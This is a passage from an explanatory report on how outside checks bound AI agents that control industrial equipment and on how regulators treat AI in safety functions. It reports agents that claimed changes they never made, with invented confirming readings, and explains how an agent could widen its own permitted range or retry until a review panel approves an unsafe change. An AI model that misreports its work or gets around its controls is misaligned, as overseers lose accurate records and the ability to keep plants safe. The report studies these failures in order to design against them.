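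A rate cap mainly delays the harm. With the cap in the table, the agent needs about an hour and a half to move the valve from 20% to 40%, but by then the tank is more than a third empty. The cap on total volume limits the harm more directly, and a limit on the tank's level does so more directly still.

Permissions and isolation are capability bounds, and they fail if the engineer overlooks a way around them. For example, if the valve agent can run programs on the controller's computer, it might change the permitted range. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent with internet access acted on a real software project because the testers had set its operating envelope too wide.

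In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) tested limits like these on a real air-handling plant in South Korea. Their agents had to raise the temperature of a test chamber or the humidity of the air leaving it. Every command went through a fixed safety layer, which checked whether the agent could change that setting, whether the value was in range, and whether a person had recently adjusted the plant. The layer also set limits on the size of each change, the total change and the time between changes.

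In 14 runs, the agents sent 61 commands and the layer refused 25. Fifteen of those named a setting that the agent was not allowed to change, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. Joo and Kim told the agents the goal but let them discover the limits from the refusals, so the refusals do not show that the agents were reckless. Sensible knowledge can lead an agent outside its envelope. Eleven of the refused commands concerned the chilled water, which should be adjusted together with the supply air, according to the plant's documentation. The agents still reached their targets in 12 of the 14 runs.

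The layer could not stop the agents from making false reports. In at least four runs, agents reported changes that they had not made. One issued no commands for more than three hours while reporting five changes, four of them with readings that supposedly confirmed the new value. The valve agent's operator should therefore get the valve's position from the controller's record, never from the agent.

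### Trying a command on a simulated plant

Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, compared several ways to check an agent's commands on a simulated chemical plant. One check runs a model of the plant forward for 30 minutes, with the command and without it. For a limit on low level, it calculates:

margin = (level − limit) ÷ (normal level − limit)

The margin is 1 in normal conditions and 0 at the limit. The check rejects a command if the plant would cross a limit, or if the smallest margin would be more than 0.2 lower than with no action.

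In the tank example, the normal level is 100% and the limit is 50%. Opening the valve to 40% leaves the tank 75% full after half an hour, so the margin falls from 1 to 0.5 and the check rejects the command. Opening it to 25% leaves the tank about 94% full, with a margin of about 0.88, so the check accepts the command. But if nobody moves the valve again, the level falls to the 50% limit after four hours. The check would miss this because it predicts only 30 minutes ahead and runs only when the agent proposes a command. A separate gauge that closes the valve at a low level would stop the draining.

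Vyas and Mercangöz tested an agent based on GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, on a simulated acetone plant. The agent tried to keep the plant running through 20 sets of faults, such as failed pumps and lost cooling. It could not bypass the plant's 11 protective interlocks. In every arrangement, software first checked that each command was in the right format and within its permitted range.

| Further check on the agent's commands | Plant stops in 20 scenarios | Saving compared with no agent |
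|---|---|---|
| No agent | 18 | – |
| None | 9 | $179,000 |
| Review by a second call to the same model | 11 | $135,000 |
| Simulation that looks for the best available action | 5 | $260,000 |
| Fixed rules | 5 | $259,000 |
| Fixed rules and the margin check | 6 | $237,000 |

The fixed rules required the agent to cite evidence from a trusted record of measurements, identify the hazard, and follow the procedure for that type of action. The model's own diagnosis did not count as evidence, so to open the tank's valve, the agent would have to cite the level reading rather than just assert that the tank was too full. The rules did not predict what a command would do.

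The second model approved some commands that preceded a stop and rejected others that might have helped. With the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the plant stopped 13 times without a further check, 15 times with the second model's review and 7 times with fixed rules. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once, so a difference of two stops could be due to chance. The fixed rules made a larger difference than the second model's review with both models. In runs where commands were checked, agents based on larger models and using a revised decision procedure had five to eight stops.

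Nearly all stops in such a plant happen because the protective system worked as intended, so the table measures lost production more than danger. The interlocks limited the danger whichever check came before them, but they acted less often when the check was better. The simulation had two advantages over a real plant: its model matched the plant exactly, and the plant's clock stopped while the agent was thinking.

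*From Detection to Action* (2026) combines the two successful methods. Software simulates the agent's proposal, and then mostly fixed rules check whether the result respects the plant's interlocks and operating envelope. If it does not, the agent receives the reasons and tries again.

### What can a panel of models add?

He and Yu's Semantic Quorum Assurance, published in June 2026, is for actions such as deleting a backup, where no simple measurement settles whether the action is safe. It works as follows:

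1. The agent writes a structured request that states what it wants to change, what must stay true afterwards, and what evidence it used.
2. Software scores the risk and selects two, four or seven reviewers. These are language models of different families, with different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator.
3. Each reviewer works in isolation, with read-only information, and signs its vote.
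4. The request passes if the weighted votes reach a threshold that rises with the risk. A confident objection from certain specialists blocks it.
5. A separate gate checks the signatures and the choice of reviewers before it makes the change.

He and Yu prove that no change can happen without the required votes. The proof assumes that every change goes through the gate, that the gate works correctly, and that nobody has stolen its keys. It does not show that an approved change is safe, because that depends on the reviewers' judgement, which He and Yu could only measure.

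They tested the system on invented changes to cloud computing systems, including 120 unsafe ones, and ran each five times.

| Who decides | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent, reviewing its own request | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Several copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| The varied panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

Several copies of one model did no better than the agent reviewing itself, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. Varied reviewers helped only to the extent that their errors differed. When He and Yu simulated reviewers that all made the same errors, the panel approved 8.4% of the unsafe changes.

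Fixed rules did badly in the cloud setting but well on the chemical plant, probably because the cloud rules checked only the form of a request, while the plant's rules could compare the request with trusted measurements. An operator should use rules wherever such measurements exist and keep a panel for questions that no rule can express.

The figure of 0.3% is encouraging but less certain than it looks. Repeated runs of one scenario are not independent, and by the earlier 3/*n* rule, even a perfect record on 120 independent scenarios would support only the claim that the rate is below about 2.5%. The scenarios also came from templates, and He and Yu did not test safety-critical physical systems. Retrying raises the risk, as with other fallible guards. If the panel passed 0.3% of unsafe requests and its errors were independent, an agent that made 100 different unsafe requests would have about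 a 26% chance of getting at least one through.

For the valve agent, a panel could judge whether a maintenance note justifies draining the tank. But if every reviewer receives the same false level reading, they may all approve. The panel typically takes 1.5 to 4 seconds, which is fast enough for the valve. The heater, however, can warm the liquid by 2 °C in four seconds at full power, so the relay cannot wait for a vote.

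### Letting the model propose but not decide

The October 2026 agenda by Zheng and colleagues applies a similar division to vehicles, drones and robots. A foundation model, a large general-purpose model of language, images or actions, may interpret a scene, suggest a plan or draft a safety rule. An independent tool checks the result wherever engineers can state precisely what counts as correct. Shields and Simplex switching limit what the model can do while the machine runs.

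The agenda reports no measurements. As is usual for such designs, any guarantee would assume correct safety rules, accurate information and a fallback controller that can recover the machine. Zheng and colleagues consider obtaining accurate information a major unsolved problem. If a vision model leaves a pedestrian out of its description of a street, a checker can apply its rules correctly to that description and still approve an action that causes a collision. The tank avoids this problem because a gauge measures its level directly, but there is no equivalent instrument for detecting pedestrians.

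Tests can help engineers calibrate how uncertain a model may be before the monitor intervenes, but they do not prove that the chosen threshold will always work.

Gopinath adds that a system can satisfy any list of forbidden behaviour by refusing every task. A specification therefore also needs to list what the system must be able to do. For the valve agent, that might include lowering the level when the inflow rises.

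### What do the security agencies advise?

In December 2025, nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, including the American cybersecurity agency CISA, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). This voluntary guidance covers the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information.

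They do not rule out other uses. They expect language models to work mostly in business networks, perhaps on data exported from the plant, while simpler predictive models work closer to the equipment. Their advice includes:

- Send data out of the plant to the AI system, without giving that system a permanent connection back in.
- Limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because a problem can grow before operators notice it.
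- Keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and decide in advance how poor the AI's performance must be to trigger the change.
- Log the AI system's actions under its own identity, separate from those of people and other machines.

Under this advice, the valve agent would receive copies of the readings and recommend an opening, and a technician would set the valve. An ordinary level controller would be ready to take over. The agent would have no part in choosing the relay's trip setting or the lowest permitted level, because those are safety decisions.

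It is less clear whether choosing an opening within those limits is also a safety decision. If the limits hold whatever the agent chooses, a bad choice mainly reduces production, and there is a reasonable case for letting the agent set the valve itself, as Joo and Kim's agents did with their plant's settings. If the limits depend on how long the valve stays open, the agent's choice affects safety, so the technician should stay involved.

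Six agencies from five countries, including Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), published broader advice in May 2026 in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). According to the summary *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access to critical systems. An account that can change one valve within a fixed range is not broad access, but an operator would still have to show that the task is low-risk.

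## What do regulators and standards ask for?

Laws bind operators directly, unlike the security agencies' advice. Many standards also bind them in practice, because regulators and assessors treat compliance as evidence of safety. Few of the main documents explicitly call for identical outputs from identical inputs. Most call for the model to stay fixed after approval, or to change only in approved ways. They differ more in how far a safety case may rely on limits imposed from outside the model.

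### Nuclear power

British nuclear law mostly sets goals. An operator must reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable but may choose how, so the law doesn't require an AI system's behaviour to be repeatable. It also doesn't guarantee that limits imposed from outside the system will be enough.

ONR used a regulatory sandbox to explore what this means for AI. In a sandbox, regulators and companies work through a proposed use before anyone applies for permission. ONR's sandbox ran from September 2025 to March 2026 and covered two uses of image analysis, both with models that stop learning before they go into service.

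In the first, AI examines radiographs of welds and separates those with defects from those it can clear. The target is the current industry standard of detecting 90% of the defects that need action, with 95% confidence. A radiographer reviews every radiograph on which the AI finds such a defect, but only a sample of those it clears.

The second use concerns radioactive waste. One AI component uses video of falling drops to estimate how runny sludge is, and advises an operator how far to fill a storage container. Another picks out particular items for sorting, and a conventional gamma detector then checks how radioactive they are.

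These outside checks catch some errors much better than others. If the weld system exactly meets its target, it misses ten of every 100 defects that need action. If the radiographer then samples one in 20 of the cleared films, there is about a 60% chance that the sample contains none of those ten. The gamma detector checks only items that the AI has picked out, so an item that the AI overlooks needs some other check. The current model detects about 80% of items, and the manual process it would replace sends none to the wrong waste category.

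ONR found no fundamental reason why either use would be incompatible with existing regulation, but whether each can meet safety requirements depends on the detailed design. ONR noted that the wider system often needs protection against AI failures, which are harder to predict than those of conventional software.

The trial safety cases claimed that the requirements are clear enough, that the system meets them at first, and that it will go on meeting them. The third claim partly substitutes for repeatability. To support it, an operator has to monitor the AI system for drift and decide how much to retest after each change. ONR also suggests relaxing any early controls that experience shows to be unnecessary. Doing so needs the same precautions as widening any other limit.

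The findings do "not represent a formal regulatory position", and a separate team will judge any real application. They are consistent with the 2024 paper by the Canadian, British and American regulators.

The international exercise on anomaly detection, mentioned in the first section, reached a similar view. NEA organised it with regulators and technical bodies from seven countries. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reported the release of the first findings on 22 April. Participants regarded defence in depth (several layers of protection) as the foundation of any safety case. They also wanted the AI to give measurable, auditable justifications for its outputs.

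They did not settle how far the other layers can compensate for the AI. NEA lists "practical boundaries for AI applications" among the subjects that still need guidance. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project* (2025) schedules later rounds for 2026 and 2027, and their topics include the use of AI to prepare safety cases. Regulators also have few precedents. IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025) describes pilot projects and limited deployment.

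### Functional safety

IEC 61508, the general standard behind the safety integrity levels used earlier, treats an AI system very differently depending on its job.

The standard discourages using AI for a safety function, such as deciding when to cut the tank's heater. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the 2010 edition does not recommend AI above level 1, the lowest of the four. A designer may still use AI if an assessor accepts the reasons. The recommendation against AI refers specifically to AI that corrects faults, so engineers have to interpret how it applies to a modern neural network.

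The standard allows the operator to treat the AI as an ordinary control system if the AI only controls the equipment and separate devices, independent of the AI, provide the protection. The operator also needs data to support the claimed rate of dangerous failures, and may not claim a rate lower than one in 100,000 hours, or about one in 11 years. The tank's assumed rate of one unsafe request a year is well above that minimum, but the engineer would still have to justify it.

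ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on functional safety and AI, warns that a system that keeps learning moves away from "rigorously tested, ideally deterministic and repeatable behaviour". It grades each use of AI by its connection to the safety function. India has adopted the same text as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

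| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A | Works inside the safety system | AI decides when the relay opens |
| B | Helps engineers to develop the safety system | AI calculates the trip setting |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Poor heater settings make the relay act more often |
| D | Has no effect on the safety function, because of separation and control | The heater is too weak ever to make the relay act |

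A second scale classifies the technology. Existing safety standards are enough for class I, such as a simple formula whose values an engineer chose by hand. Class II needs additional methods. For class III, no known method yet reduces the risk sufficiently. Deep-learning models are usually in class II or III.

The report rules out learning in service at levels A to C and has no solution for class III at those levels. At level D, it accepts any class and allows the AI to keep learning, so with enough separation the AI does not have to be repeatable.

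However, level D is hard to reach. The report's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act, as the AI system does in a tank with a powerful heater and a relay. An engineer might argue for level D using the earlier calculation, whose result does not depend on the number of unsafe requests, but it is unclear whether an assessor would accept its conditions.

Ladkin (2024) objects in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that the report's description of AI does not fit controllers. The report describes a model that answers queries, for example with a prediction, whereas a neural network on NASA's NF-15B research aircraft adjusted the commands that moved the control surfaces. The objection also applies to the tank's AI system, because it issues commands. The usage levels are still useful, though, because they depend on the AI's role regardless of the form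 of its output.

The bigger limitation is that the report contains no requirements. Hume (2024) points out in *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that the report offers terms and considerations but no rules for achieving a safety integrity level. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to fill that gap. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the first part will set requirements for AI inside safety functions and for conventional safety functions that protect a system controlled by AI. TS 22440 was still in development in spring 2026. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the worked examples, was a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April.

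### Machinery in the European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It accepts that a machine may have "self-evolving behaviour", meaning that its behaviour can develop through machine learning, and it puts limits around that behaviour:

- The control system must not make the machine act outside its "defined task and movement space".
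- The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.
- Software that performs safety functions must allow data about its safety decisions to be recorded and kept for a year.

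The first of these comes close to legally requiring an operating envelope. For a robot arm, the movement space could be a fenced cell. For the tank, the task could be to keep the liquid between 150 and 185 °C.

An outside body has to assess any self-evolving machine-learning system that performs a safety function. A manufacturer who leaves the safety function to a relay avoids that particular requirement, which is a practical reason to keep the AI and the safeguard separate.

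### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act imposes extra duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk, and two of its articles bear directly on limits. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. Article 15 requires the system to have appropriate accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently in both throughout its life. Developers may use backups and fail-safe plans to achieve robustness.

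Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently. This is a weaker demand than repeatability, because a system's outputs can vary while its accuracy stays the same. External limits alone cannot meet Article 15, because they can make an inaccurate system safe without making it accurate. An automatic relay also does not replace the human oversight required by Article 14.

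Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because the supporting standards were late. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

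*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* takes machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk regime and requires the European Commission to write equivalent duties into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers should then need one assessment instead of two. Machines will have to stay within their task and movement space from January 2027, about 18 months before the additional AI duties apply.

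The amendment also narrows the term "safety component", which helps determine whether an AI system is high-risk. An AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it only optimises performance. The tank's AI system is there to save electricity, so it probably has no safety function, whereas an AI system that decided when to open the relay would have one. The hazard is the same in both cases, and other product law still requires the manufacturer to control it.

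### Aviation

Aviation has the standard that relies most openly on external limits. ASTM F3269, a voluntary industry standard whose title refers to methods to "safely bound" aircraft behaviour, describes a design much like the Simplex architecture. Engineers focus their assurance work on the monitor, the switch and the fallback (which the standard calls a recovery function). A manufacturer must still persuade the aviation regulator to accept this approach for a particular aircraft.

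The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives limits a supporting role. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that developers freeze before approval. EASA asks for evidence about the data, the training and the finished model, and if too much risk remains, the developer adds another layer of protection. EASA began consulting on formal specifications in November 2025. The EU's 2026 amendment extends the Commission's duty to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

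In the United States, the FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that learns in service, and deals with the first before the second. In later research for the agency, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) examined how much assurance an argument about the AI itself can provide. Their paper, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, studies a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the centre of the runway after touchdown, using neural networks to estimate the aircraft's position and heading from camera images. For research purposes, they assumed the system had to meet level A, aviation's most demanding assurance level.

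Paul and colleagues built their argument around three properties. Intent means that engineers have correctly described what the system should do. Correctness means that the system does it in all foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that anything else the system does is harmless. They traced hazards from the whole aircraft down to the networks, and wrote requirements for the networks and for the flight management system that receives their estimates.

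They found the approach promising but wanted more work on its robustness and practicality. They also concluded that existing certification standards may be inadequate for AI. This is not FAA policy, and a structured argument for an imaginary system does not show that a real network could reach level A.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a plan for changing a device when it approves the device itself. Under its AI guidance, finalised in December 2024, the plan should include the intended changes, the method for developing and testing each one, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. The guidance is not binding, but a 2022 law gives the FDA the power to approve these plans.

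Such a plan limits how the model may change. For an insulin pump that uses a neural network, it might allow retraining on new glucose data if every new version passes the same tests. The pump would still need a separate limit on the dose.

British regulators are considering similar plans. The *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, from a sandbox for medical devices, concludes that controlled tests do not reproduce real-world performance well enough, so evidence must also come from monitoring after approval. The earlier *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* includes a case study on language models that invent information or give varying answers.

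### Should AI perform a safety function at all?

Most of these rules allow AI to control a machine as long as something else keeps the machine safe. The dispute is mainly about whether AI should be allowed to provide that protection.

Much of current practice supports keeping AI out of safety-critical uses. The Bureau of Indian Standards text acknowledges that some functional safety standards forbid AI outright. Ladkin argues that the techniques in IEC 61508 cannot deal with software whose workings nobody can analyse, and that engineers still dispute whether statistics could make up for this. iTeh's *Railway Applications* describes a proposed amendment to a railway software standard that would encourage AI, but only in areas that are not safety-critical. The security agencies' advice on language models is similar.

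The case for allowing AI is that it can do safety tasks that simpler equipment cannot, such as recognising a pedestrian, and can add to the protection of a conventional guard. Usage level C in TR 5469 includes AI that clearly reduces risk further and whose failure would not make the overall risk unacceptable.

That extra protection is risky if the engineer relies on it to justify a weaker hard stop. Suppose a second AI system monitors the tank and turns the heater off early in nine out of ten dangerous situations, so the hard stop has to act once in ten years instead of once a year. If the engineer includes this in the calculation, the stop is allowed to fail 5 times in 100 demands instead of 5 in 1,000, so a cheaper one at safety integrity level 1 would do. But if the AI system then catches nothing, the tank overheats ten times as often as the operator's target allows. If the engineer keeps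 the better stop, the AI system's failure only returns the tank to its original level of risk, provided that the AI cannot interfere with the stop.

A fatal crash in Arizona in March 2018 shows the danger of replacing a guard. An experimental Uber car hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Ladkin recounts that its software detected her but kept reclassifying her in the last five seconds. Volvo, which made the car, had fitted automatic braking, but this was disabled in favour of Uber's own system, which braked only a fraction of a second before the impact. Volvo's system might not have prevented the collision, but it was a layer of protection independent of Uber's software.

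When a simple instrument can measure a hazard, the sensible compromise is to allow AI as an extra layer of protection but leave it out of the risk calculation. This does not resolve the dispute for automated cars, because their safeguards may themselves need AI.

### The requirements compared

| Sector | Must the AI be repeatable? | Role of external limits | Evidence demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| British nuclear sites | No fixed rule; the sandbox considered only models that had finished learning | Often necessary, and can reduce reliance on the AI | A safety case showing that risk is as low as reasonably practicable and will stay so |
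| Functional safety (IEC 61508 and TR 5469) | No learning in service, unless the AI cannot affect the safety function | Can carry the argument if they are independent | Data on dangerous failures, proof of separation and a reliable guard |
| EU machinery | No; behaviour may evolve | Compulsory task and movement space | A risk assessment, safety records and, for machine learning in safety functions, an outside assessment |
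| EU high-risk AI | Consistent performance, not identical outputs | A means of stopping is compulsory, but limits do not replace accuracy | Tests, technical documentation and logs |
| Aviation | EASA's guidance expects a frozen model | Central in ASTM F3269, supplementary for EASA | Assurance of the guard and usually of the AI |
| US medical devices | No; the model may change within an approved plan | The plan limits changes to the model, while other limits control what the device does | Test methods, pass marks and an assessment of each planned change |
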